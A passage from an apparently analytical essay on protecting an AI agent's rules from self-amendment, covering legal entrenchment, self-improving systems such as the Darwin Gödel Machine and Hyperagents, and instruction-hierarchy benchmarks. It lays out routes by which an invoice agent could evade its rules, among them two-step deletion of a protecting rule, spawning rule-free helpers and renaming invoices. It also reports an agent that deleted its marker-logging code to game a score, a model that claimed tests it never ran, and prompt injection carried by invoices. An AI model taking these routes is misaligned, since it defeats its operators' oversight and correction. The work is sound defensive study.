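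A real contradiction follows if one principle uses a variable to cover all the reports. Halbach and Rossi derive one from Visser's typed version because their principle has a variable for the level number. A designer who adds such a variable, so that rules can mention "every level below this one", must therefore ensure that the levels end. Without the variable, a consistency proof could give false reassurance.

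Graham Priest objects that Yablo's list is circular after all. Nobody can write out infinitely many sentences, so we have to specify them with a single formula, which amounts to "no number greater than x satisfies this formula". The formula refers to itself even though none of the sentences does. If Priest is right, a check for loops might catch the paradox in the template all the helpers share but would miss it in a log of their reports.

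The simplest remedy is to limit depth. If a job needs more helpers than the limit allows, the agent must finish it another way or ask a person to raise the limit.

### Amendment in two steps

An agent can also get around levels by first removing the rule that forbids a change and then making the change. The US Constitution forbids any amendment that deprives a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it does not explicitly protect this prohibition from amendment. Read literally, the text allows one amendment that deletes the prohibition and a second that gives California more senators than Wyoming. Suber's chapter *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* reports that most commentators treat the prohibition as protecting itself, since it would otherwise be pointless.

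R5 in the invoice agent's rulebook has the same gap. It requires the finance manager's signature on every level-1 rule, but R5 is at level 2, and no rule requires a signature there. An agent that may make any edit the rules don't forbid could delete R5 and then R3. Neither edit breaks a rule in force at the time, so a reviewer who checks the edits one by one finds no violation.

The remedy is a clause that also protects itself. Suber compares it to a prison with two doors, where the prisoner has to open the outer door first but can't reach it from inside. Douglas Linder, whom Suber quotes, sees no important difference between using one amendment to repeal a protected rule and using two, since a single amendment can repeal both the rule and the clause protecting it. Similarly, in software, one command can replace a whole file. A gate should therefore compare the rulebook before and after a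 batch of edits and reject the batch if R5 has changed, regardless of the steps in between.

Strong protection also preserves mistakes. New Mexico's constitution protected four sections on voting and education by requiring three-quarters of voters statewide and two-thirds in every county to approve any change. Eleven attempts to amend one of these sections failed. In 1968 the state's supreme court struck down the county requirement because it gave some people's votes more weight than others'.

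In New Mexico, a protected rule may also have changed without anyone editing it. Section 1 of the amendment article allowed the legislature to propose constitutional amendments at "any regular session", and section 5 allowed changes to section 1 only through a constitutional convention. At the time, the legislature met only in odd-numbered years. A 1964 amendment to a different article introduced annual sessions but limited those in even-numbered years to a list of subjects that did not include constitutional amendments.

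The state's attorney general, Boston Witt, read "regular session" as including the new annual sessions and concluded that the change had amended section 1 by implication, without a convention. The next attorney general, James Maloney, concluded that the phrase kept its old meaning, so section 1 had not changed. They agreed that the legislature could not propose amendments in even-numbered years. It considered eight amendments in 1970 anyway, and Maloney doubted that a court would strike them down if voters approved them.

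R1 has a similar weakness. A designer can lock its text but leave the definition of "invoice" in an unprotected settings file. The designer can protect the definitions too, but each one uses further words that also need defining, so the protected part keeps growing and the company can change less and less without special approval.

### Ross's puzzle about the highest rule

If each protecting rule needs protection from a higher one, the series has to end with a rule that has nothing above it. The Scandinavian legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that such a rule cannot authorise its own replacement. Suppose the rulebook's highest rule makes a change valid if and only if the finance manager signs it. The company wants to give this power to the auditor instead:

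1. A change is valid if and only if the finance manager signs it.
2. The finance manager has signed the new rule.
3. So the new rule is valid: a change is valid if and only if the auditor signs it.

Line 3 contradicts line 1 whenever only one of them signs. The conclusion of a valid argument cannot contradict premises that are consistent with each other, so Ross concluded that the old rule cannot make the new one valid.

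The obvious reply is that the two rules are never in force together. In the chapter *Self-Application*, Suber answers on Ross's behalf that the new rule gets its authority from the old one, so the argument that transfers the authority has to mention both. Ross also thought a rule about its own amendment was meaningless, because spelling out what it refers to would never end. H. L. A. Hart replied that an amendment clause also refers to all the other clauses, which gives it definite content, and Suber agrees.

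Suber accepts that self-amendment is contradictory but denies that this makes it unlawful. By Suber's count, 47 US states have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court has struck down any of these changes. On this view, law gets its authority from the people and officials who accept it, and they can accept a contradiction.

Ross's own solution was to add another level. According to Suber's chapter *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Ross held that every legal system has an unwritten, unamendable rule above its constitution. Under this rule, people must obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Suber calls this "a rudimentary theory of types", and objects that the only reason to believe in the rule is that it would remove the contradiction. Ross also has no argument for stopping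 after one hidden level.

Even if Ross's puzzle is a real contradiction, it doesn't stop an agent from overwriting its rules. The computer stores the new text and uses it from then on, without deriving it from the old. However, a designer can write the unamendable rule that Ross could only assume, and put it where the agent can't edit it. Suber's reply still applies to the people in charge, who can replace the top level whenever they agree to.

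Those people could also give this power away. Hart distinguishes *self-embracing* power, which includes the power to limit itself permanently, from *continuing* power, which does not. If the finance manager's power is self-embracing, the manager would lose control over R1 by signing "Nobody may ever change R1", and an agent might ask for that signature. Continuing power prevents this, but it also stops the manager from permanently locking a good rule.

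### Gates that the agent can amend from above

The gated tower stores each gate's policy one level up, behind another gate. If the upper gate is too lenient, a program can use the same two steps, first submitting a weaker policy for the lower gate and then submitting the change that the old policy would have rejected. If the upper gate is too strict for this but the gate above it is lenient, the attack takes three steps. Adding a level only lengthens the attack unless the top gate is both strict and fixed.

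A designer could make each gate accept a new policy only if it rejects everything that the current policy rejects. The agent could then tighten the lower policies but never loosen them. This is a serious drawback if a policy is wrong. A policy of conservative extension, for example, forbids the correction of some bugs, and nothing inside the tower could ever relax it.

Limits on the number of changes need the same care. Illinois once allowed voters to consider only one constitutional amendment at a time. In 1950 a single amendment, the Gateway Amendment, raised the limit to three. A gate that accepts one change a week would likewise let an agent use one of those changes to raise the limit.

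Douglas Hofstadter suggested in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that some level always stays untouched. The passage in *Lecture 6 Quotes* uses M. C. Escher's picture of two hands that draw each other. Neither hand comes first, but Escher drew both from outside the picture. Similarly, thoughts can change one another with no clear order, while the neurons underneath, which Hofstadter calls the "inviolate substrate", follow the same rules throughout. In a reflective tower, the corresponding level is at the top, because each level runs the one below.

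Hofstadter is probably right that some level always stays fixed, but that level may not contain any rule a designer cares about. A processor carries out the same instructions before and after the agent raises its limit from 500 euros to 50,000. People can't change how their neurons work just by thinking, but they can by drinking alcohol or having brain surgery. The laws of physics stay fixed even then, but they don't prevent duplicate payments. The designer has to choose a level that contains the important rules and work to keep it fixed.

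### Rules stored in the world

*Embedded Agency* contrasts someone playing a video game, who can affect the game only through the controller, with an agent made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings. Proofs about levels usually describe an agent like the player. The invoice agent is the second kind, because its rules are stored on a physical disk, where other programs and people can change them.

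The agent might lack permission to write to the rule file but still manage the company's backups, so it could bring back last year's rules by restoring an old backup. An agent can also falsify the information a rule depends on without changing the rule. H59 did this with its list of discoverers, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, did it when it gamed its score.

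Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, discuss a gate that accepts an agent's change to itself only if the agent remains useful and correctable. They argue that the gate protects nothing if the agent can edit it, because then "it is another object of optimization". An agent that improves itself by removing obstacles has the same reason to remove the gate as to remove slow code. This can happen without hostility if the agent's search for improvements includes changes to the gate.

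Wang and colleagues list several places for a gate, including hardware, a separate monitoring program and an outside approval system, and note that each has limits. Read-only hardware protects the stored rules but not the data they use, and correcting a mistake may require a visit from a technician. A person who approves changes can reject a bad one that no program was written to catch, but may approve requests without reading them when there are many. A tamper-proof log doesn't prevent bad changes, but the company can use it to find which change to undo. For the invoice agent, the best place for the gate is probably the bank, so that no payment over 500 euros goes through without the manager's approval, whatever the agent's rulebook contains. The company then has to pay for and maintain a second system, which protects only actions that go through the bank.

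### Successors without levels

An agent that cannot change its own rules may still be able to build another agent that lacks them. Suppose the invoice agent writes a small program to handle a backlog and gives it the bank password. R1 to R5 all concern the agent and its rulebook, and the new program has no rulebook. If the program then pays a large invoice, the agent has neither edited a rule nor paid the invoice itself.

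This can happen without any intention to escape the rules. *Embedded Agency* notes that if an agent gives a subordinate a narrow goal, such as making money, the subordinate may propose plans that make money but ruin what the agent wanted. An agent may also create such a subordinate by accident. If it searches through many possible programs for one that clears the backlog, the best one it finds may do its own planning. Because the search selects for speed, it would not favour a program with levels.

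One remedy is to require every program the agent creates to carry the same rulebook and pass through the same gate. But someone has to decide what counts as creating a program. A spreadsheet formula probably doesn't count, and a script that calls another company's agent probably should. So the company should also limit the access the agent can hand over. If the bank issues a separate password for each approved program, the invoice agent has no general password to pass on. The drawback is that every new helper has to wait for approval, including the many that would have been harmless.

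### The same words with a different meaning

A rule's effect can also change while its text stays the same and its signature remains valid. Suppose the accounting system's "amount" field has always included a 19% sales tax, and an update makes it exclude the tax. An invoice for 590 euros now appears as 495.80 euros, so under R1 the agent pays it without asking.

*Embedded Agency* describes a deeper version, called an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent discovers that its goal uses concepts that do not match the world. For instance, the company might switch to suppliers who charge tiny sums continuously and send no invoices. R1 and R2 would then not clearly apply to any of the agent's payments, and the agent would have to decide how to interpret them.

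In a trained model, the part that interprets the words can change too. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides an agent into five layers: its original training, later training for good behaviour, a written self-description, memory, and changes to its weights while in use. These are parts of an agent, not levels that refer to one another. Tallam notes that editing the self-description changes an instruction, while editing the weights changes what interprets it. People can easily read and restore the self-description, but predicting what the agent will do from its stored memories or weights is much harder.

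Tallam tested whether restoring the visible layer restores behaviour. The agent was a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, with a self-description that called for careful answers and openness about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for short, decisive answers, then gave the agent a series of conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence. The agent decided what to store in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original self-description and kept the memories. A larger model, gpt-4.1, scored the answers to five tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment:

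| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Openness about uncertainty | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Yes | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Yes | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the original self-description was restored. Almost all of the shift in openness about uncertainty also remained. Someone who read only the restored self-description would have expected a cautious agent.

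This test was small, with only five tasks and one family of models. It also lacked an important control, an agent that had the same conversations under the original self-description. Users who kept rewarding speed might have made that agent just as decisive, in which case the memories would explain the result without the temporary edit. Either way, the practical problem remains that the agent's memories worked against its correct self-description.

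Tallam also ran a larger pilot with two small models from different companies, ten tasks and a fixed set of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers as the memory. Tallam measured how far each answer's meaning moved from the original agent's answer. After the restoration, the average ratio was 0.78 for one model and 0.80 for the other. But the edited self-description alone had moved the answers about as far as the memories did under the restored self-description. Tallam therefore accepts that the pilot cannot separate a lasting effect of the edit from the ordinary effect of giving a model different text.

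Wang and colleagues worry about a further kind of drift, in which an agent keeps its written principles and its good test results but responds less and less to correction. They compared a toy classifier that stopped training at a fixed limit with one that continued past it. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% with the limit and 91.5% without it. The same amount of corrective training then improved the longer-trained version by 0.0044, compared with 0.0050 for the other. That is about 12% less, but the difference is much smaller than the reported spread of either figure, and the classifier did not modify itself. The experiment illustrates the worry but gives little reason to think that this drift happens in real agents.

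Freezing the text of a rule does not prevent this kind of drift. A company can save the agent's self-description, memories and weights together, and restore them all if the agent's behaviour changes. It also needs a fixed set of test cases, such as the 590-euro invoice, to run after every update to the agent or the systems around it. Restoring a saved copy erases anything useful the agent has learned since that copy was made, and the tests detect only the changes in meaning that someone thought to test for.

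## Self-improving programs with a fixed or an editable top level

If an agent cannot change the procedure by which it improves itself, it cannot fix a flaw in that procedure, and the flaw slows every later improvement. The strongest version of this objection to a fixed level is that a self-improving program should have no fixed software at all. Since 2025, researchers have built programs that can edit more and more of themselves, and their experiments give some idea of how much a fixed level limits improvement.

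### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He was responding to general problem solvers with a hardwired search procedure, such as Levin's universal search. The running time of these solvers grows no faster than it has to as problems get larger, but they can still be slower than necessary by a constant factor, which Schmidhuber puts at typically far more than 10^1000. They can never remove this slowdown because they cannot rewrite their search procedure.

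The Gödel machine starts with one part that deals with its environment and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function that measures success. The search works like this:

1. The searcher runs short programs called *proof techniques*. These may read any part of the machine's state, including the searcher's own code, but may write only to a reserved area.
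2. A proof technique writes a candidate rewrite there and builds a proof about it. The available instructions can add only axioms, valid inferences and recorded facts about the machine's state, so no invalid step can get into the proof.
3. A checking instruction tests whether the last line of the proof states that running the candidate now has higher expected utility than continuing as before.
4. If so, the machine runs the candidate, which may rewrite everything except a few items that belong to the hardware, such as the clock. The searcher and the check are not exempt.

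Until step 4, the machine can read its rules but not revise them. After that, it can revise any rule in its software. A simple rewrite might double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The proof then only has to show that the time saved over the machine's lifetime makes up for the time it takes to install the change.

Even here, the machine's ability to read its own state is limited. The instruction pointer, which records the instruction the machine is running, changes while the machine reads it. The machine therefore checks whether a part of its state will stay the same before recording a fact about that part.

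In step 3, continuing as before could include finding a better rewrite later, so the machine accepts a candidate only if it can prove that acting now is better than waiting. The proof must also account for the candidate's effect on all later rewrites, which is why Schmidhuber describes the metalevels as "collapsed into one". Such proofs may be hard to find, partly because of the Löbian obstacle.

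An invoice agent built this way would keep R5, the rule that requires the manager's signature, only until it proved that deleting R5 would raise its expected utility. It could also replace its utility function with one that is better by the old one's standard. If the company's utility function counted only the number of invoices paid, the agent would probably delete R5 soon.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

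For most changes to a real agent, nobody can prove in advance that they will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proofs with tests. Their system, the DGM, starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent agent from an archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
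2. The parent gets a proposal for an improvement, based on logs of its past test runs, and makes the change in its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to Python projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a routine that tries a task several times and picks the best attempt.

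The DGM can edit an agent's prompts, tools and workflow. Despite its name, it has a fixed top level, because it cannot edit the language model's weights, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

That top level may account for much of the progress. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) analysed the DGM's public logs and found no detectable tendency for edits to fix the failures that prompted them. The agents' diagnoses may therefore have mattered less than the fixed process that tested many variants and built on the good ones.

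### Gaming a score

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the agents. When its input got very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one log, it listed six passing tests that it had never run.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. A scoring function checked for such cases and gave each agent up to 2 points. One variant scored 1.67 without cheating, in a lineage that tried measures such as deleting invented results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers, although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone. The model then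 had no markers to imitate, so the scoring function detected no imitated tool use.

The agents in this experiment could not see or edit the scoring function. The markers were the weak point because the agents could edit the code that contained them. As with EURISKO's H59, the evidence changed while the scoring method stayed the same. A designer can prevent this particular trick by moving the logging to a program outside the agent.

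Zhang and colleagues also report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the scoring functions, though they give no rates. Seeing the functions showed the agents which changes would raise the score, without expanding what they were able to change.

Read access can help an agent satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, even if the agent can't edit any code. Suppose the invoice agent reads the program that counts duplicate payments for R3 and finds that it compares invoice numbers. The agent could pay invoice 1041 a second time as "1041-A". R3 would be unchanged, and the count would stay at zero. The company could hide the counting program and still let the agent read R3, but an honest agent could then not use the program to catch its own mistakes before paying.

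### Hyperagents

The DGM relies on a hand-written step that turns test logs into an instruction for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Hyperagents* that this step limits what the agents can become. It also suits only coding, where an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not get better at editing its own code. Adding another level to improve the fixed step would only create the same problem at the new level.

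The Hyperagents system combines the part that does the tasks and the part that makes improvements in one editable program. The improving part starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, and it can rewrite itself. The language model, the tests, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

The main comparison used two kinds of task. In paper review, an agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers ran each version five times for 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on test tasks, with 95% confidence intervals:

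| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Metalevel frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| DGM, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

With the metalevel frozen, the initial improver makes every change throughout the run. The full system did significantly better than this version on both tasks, but five runs is a small sample. With five pairs, the exact form of the statistical test used here gives p < 0.05 only if the test is one-sided and the full system does better in every pair.

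The gap in paper review also looks larger than it is. The initial agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format. In one round, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so fixing the format alone would earn about half the marks. The frozen improver usually failed to make even that fix. This may also have lowered its robot score, because an agent that failed the first few tasks of either kind was never fully evaluated on the other.

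The last row of the table is the most important for a designer. For this comparison, the researchers rewrote the DGM's fixed step by hand to suit the new tasks. The full system's medians were higher than this customised DGM's, but not significantly. On Polyglot, which the original fixed step suited well, Hyperagents reached 26.7% and the DGM had reached 30.7%. So a fixed procedure that suits the task may reduce performance little or not at all. However, the customised DGM is only partly frozen. Its fixed step decides what to change, but the agent that carries out the change can still rewrite itself.

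A transfer experiment gives better evidence about freezing. The researchers froze improvers that had developed during the paper and robot runs, then had them build agents that grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The best agents reached a median of 0.630 after 50 rounds, compared with 0.0 for the frozen initial improver. Transferring only the improver gave almost the same gain, 0.620, while transferring only the part that does the tasks gave 0.100. When the transferred improvers could keep rewriting themselves, the median after 200 rounds was 0.640. A frozen improver therefore did about as well as an editable one, provided it was already good when frozen.

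These improvers had developed useful procedures for recording scores across rounds and storing what had worked. One also detected that its reviewers were accepting nearly everything.

Zhang and colleagues also let the system edit the rule for choosing parents. Starting from random choice, every run rediscovered a known method that balances high-scoring candidates against rarely chosen ones. The average test score over both tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with a fixed rule written by hand. None of these differences was significant, but they give no reason to think that the fixed rule limited the system's performance.

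All these comparisons count rounds rather than computing power, and an agent that rewrites itself may use more computing power per round. *Dalek* (2026) cites evidence that, on equal budgets, automatically rewriting the code around a model does not consistently beat letting the model compute for longer on each task.

### What revising the improver cannot add

An agent that can rewrite its own improver might seem able to reach abilities that no fixed program could have. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that it cannot, in the following sense. Let A be all the outside sources of answers that an agent may consult. Suppose the agent revises its solver, its tests and its improver as often as it likes, and always ends up giving a yes-or-no answer. Then one unchanging program with access to A can give the same answers:

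1. The program stores a complete description of the agent, including its improver, as data.
2. It works out what the agent does next. If the agent revises its improver, the program updates the description.
3. It repeats step 2 until the agent answers, and then gives that answer.

This argument requires that a program with access to A could carry out every revision. Self-revision therefore cannot solve, for example, the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. If A contains answers that no program could compute, the agent can use them, but it still cannot solve a harder version of the halting problem.

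The theorem does not limit practical improvement, because it does not account for time or memory. An agent could keep a growing table of past answers and respond faster over time, even though a slower fixed program could compute the same answers. The DGM's agents were written in Python, which can express any computation, so freezing the improver did not rule out any computable task in principle.

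The only benefit an editable improver can offer an agent is finding good programs sooner. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a program accepts every change and steps through all possible versions of itself that share a fixed core. It reaches each version after a finite number of steps, but most would take too long to reach in practice.

Lu also ran an experiment with a protected gate and an editable procedure below it. The agent has to learn a hidden rule by asking a teacher about rows of 12 bits. The teacher answers 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, but the agent doesn't know which bits count. A *query program* picks the questions, and the gate blocks any question whose answer already follows from earlier answers. For example, if we know the answers for two rows, we also know the answer for the row that has a 1 wherever exactly one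 of them does.

Halfway through, the inputs that came up most often changed. Lu measured the share of inputs whose answers were already certain, averaged over the time before the last question:

| Query program | Share already certain after the change |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 9.4% |
| Revised by the agent | 49.7% |
| Fixed rule: pick the question that settles most of the current sample | 53.2% |

Freezing the program hurt performance once conditions changed. But the fixed rule did slightly better than self-revision and took about a ninth of the time (0.50 milliseconds against 4.67). Every version learned the target rule perfectly after exactly 12 questions, because the gate prevented wasted questions however bad the query program was.

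### Later systems

Several systems from the second half of 2026 let the agent edit its improver but not the process that judges the result. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent built on Claude Opus 5.5, the improver's own prompt and procedure are among the files that it may change. Each proposal has to state the evidence for the change, the cause of the problem and the failures that it should fix. A fixed kernel then applies these rules:

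- The proposal may change at most 12 files, and the kernel's own files must stay identical to the last byte.
- Scores must not fall by more than 0.03, either on the tasks used for improvement or on a separate set.
- The new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run.
- If the score rises by more than 0.3, a person has to review the change before it takes effect.

The last rule is a sensible response to gaming, because a sudden perfect score, like that of the variant that removed the markers, is suspicious. The kernel also checks each prediction against the results, and the system relies less often on an improver whose predictions keep failing.

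Mathematics allows a particularly strong gate. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents may rewrite how they look for proofs and how they improve, but only the proof checker Lean decides whether they have solved a problem. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) is more restrictive, letting a model rewrite the text that explains how to analyse failures while the gate, safety constraints and outer loop stay fixed.

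A designer can also separate levels in time. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) extends Hyperagents with a component that forecasts the effect of each change. The agent may revise this forecaster only in a separate phase, and the system discards any edits the agent makes to it while working on its tasks.

*Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite its code, its prompts and its description of itself, subject to review by several models. It may not delete or demote its five core principles, and the operator must always be able to stop every process at once. This top level is meant to keep people in control, so test scores are weak evidence of whether it is worth having.

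More freedom has not clearly produced better agents. In *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), Hyperagents could edit its whole repository on the Combat task but kept no changes to its metalevel. It still scored 1.433, while three systems that concentrated on changing their improvers scored 1.326 or less. Those systems started from different code, so the comparison is loose. *MetaShare* (2026) extends the Hyperagents approach with a fixed gate and fixed rules for reusing past lessons. It matched or exceeded Hyperagents' quality in five domains and found its best agent in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer generations. For three of the domains, however, the comparison uses published Hyperagents scores instead of new runs.

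Editable rules may also lose the effect their designer wanted. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different written values, such as openness or conservation, and let some agents revise them. Openness agents scored lower when they could revise their values than when the values were fixed, conservation agents scored higher, and the rest showed no detectable change. The differences between the groups shrank to a third of what they were with fixed values. A company that had picked openness because it worked best would have lost part of the benefit by allowing revision.

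The process that judges the agent is the hardest part to make changeable. EURISKO depended on Lenat to judge its results and prune bad heuristics, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve with the agents. This may be an artificial example of the deepest change in Koch's classification, a change to the criterion itself. Letting the evaluators evolve is appealing because a fixed test stops being informative once the agents have mastered it. However, the evaluators could become more lenient, and detecting this would require another test that neither they nor the agents can change.

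None of the main Hyperagents experiments made the tests editable, so they cannot show how much performance is lost by keeping tests fixed. They do show that freezing a poor improver hurts performance a lot, while freezing a good one seems to hurt it little. The company could therefore let the invoice agent revise how it searches for duplicate payments and how it picks its next improvement, but prevent it from changing R5, the payment log and the test invoices. Once the agent's way of improving itself works well, the company could freeze that too, and make it editable again when suppliers change their invoice formats.

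## Whether trained models honour the levels

The rules that stayed fixed in those self-improving programs were ordinary code. Now suppose the invoice agent is a language model, and the company has written R1 to R5 at the top of its *prompt*, the text that the model receives before it answers. No parser rejects a rule with the wrong subscript, and no compiler keeps quoted text apart from running code. The prompt is a single sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, containing the company's rules, the finance manager's requests and the text of every invoice the agent opens. Chat software adds special tokens to mark where each part came from, but these are also just input, and their effect depends on the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

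A level in such a model is therefore a learned habit, and part of it forms without anyone planning it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the answers in training conversations almost always follow the *system message*, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The model therefore learns to give that part of the prompt more influence. The habit can also fail. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when the markers around a passage indicate one source and its writing style suggests another, the style has more effect on how the model represents the passage internally. So a model might give an invoice too much weight if it is written like a company policy.

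### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers call the intended ranking an *instruction hierarchy*. In OpenAI's version, the system message comes first, then the developer's message, the user's message and finally the results of tools such as web searches. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the i-th source, counting from the top:

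- If some response is in both Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ, then Bᵢ contains the responses that are in both.
- Otherwise, Bᵢ is the same as Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the system message forbids payments over 500 euros without approval. The finance manager, as the user, asks for answers in German, so the allowed responses are those in German that respect the limit. An invoice then arrives with a demand for immediate payment of 700 euros. No allowed response satisfies the demand, so it has no effect. Taken literally, the rule of ignoring input that no allowed response can satisfy would also discard any harmless request in the same invoice, such as one to quote a reference number, but the aim is to ignore only the part that conflicts.

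An instruction hierarchy is weaker than stratification. Tarski's grammar prevents a low-level sentence from mentioning a higher-level rule, whereas a user may mention the system message and even ask the model to drop it. The model is just supposed to refuse. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the hierarchy to a "no write up" constraint, under which a source may not override anything above it.

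OpenAI first trained a model this way in 2024. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example:

- *Compatible instructions.* They took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split it into pieces and put the pieces at different levels. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at the top.
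- *Conflicting instructions.* The model learned to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not continue.

Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to *jailbreaks*, which try to get round a model's safety training, improved by over 30%, although the training data contained none. The model also refused some harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues assumed that every instruction in a web page or tool result should be ignored. That rule is too simple for the invoice agent, because an invoice is itself a request from an outsider, and the agent should sometimes pay it.

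### Early tests of the ranking

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models from 2024 on conflicting instructions whose results a program could score. In one example, the system message asked for at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. Given only one such instruction, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When two conflicted, they followed only the system message's instruction in 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, depending on the model. When nothing indicated which instruction ranked higher, all six tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals.

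GPT-4o did better when the ranking was written out in words. Its rate rose from 47.0% to 71.4% when the researchers labelled the two instructions and asked it to prioritise the first, and to 75.1% when this request was in the user's message. GPT-4o could apply a ranking stated in the prompt, but had only partly learned to give the system message priority without being told to.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores with and without conflicting instructions on 3,538 examples, which included formatting, translation, password protection and tool use. With conflicts, GPT-4o's score fell from 91.9 to 70.0 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 92.3 to 14.0. OpenAI's hierarchy training probably explains much of the difference between the two drops.

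### Newer models and harder conflicts

The best models of early 2026 do much better. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user challenged the system message. In others, a tool result contained an instruction that the user had not given. The table shows how often the higher-ranked source prevailed:

| Model | System over user | User over tool result |
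|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Testing Grok 4.20 only on requests from a company's own staff would give a misleading impression of how it handles invoices. Results also depended on the particular rule or hidden instruction. On average, models followed a system rule banning one tool 89.5% of the time, but followed a rule banning every tool only 53.2% of the time. They resisted 94.0% of hidden instructions to close other people's support tickets, but only 45.9% of those to switch languages. An instruction hidden in an invoice might therefore fail to trigger a payment but still change how the agent reports the invoice.

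Compliance depends partly on how the system message is worded, although its rank alone should be enough. When the message also told the model to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. The scores are a limited measure of safety because a model could often pass by refusing, and the conflicts came from fixed templates rather than from attackers who adapt to the model.

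Real sources of instructions differ in their position, their official role and the label in their text, and earlier tests generally changed these together. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied them separately in 14 models with downloadable weights, most of them run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. According to Guo and colleagues, however, OpenAI's rule is that the later of two equally ranked instructions prevails. When the lines were in separate messages, the models followed the first 23% to 63% of the time.

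Putting a policy in the official role helped surprisingly little. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later messages, every Qwen model usually followed the later messages. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which had hierarchy training, mostly followed the policy when they had to choose a tool or a file. Even in those tasks, every model followed the policy less often in the official role than in an ordinary user message labelled as the operator's policy, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Anyone who can write a user message can type that label. The models also mentioned or hedged the conflict in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one side, so the company would rarely learn that a model hadn't followed its policy.

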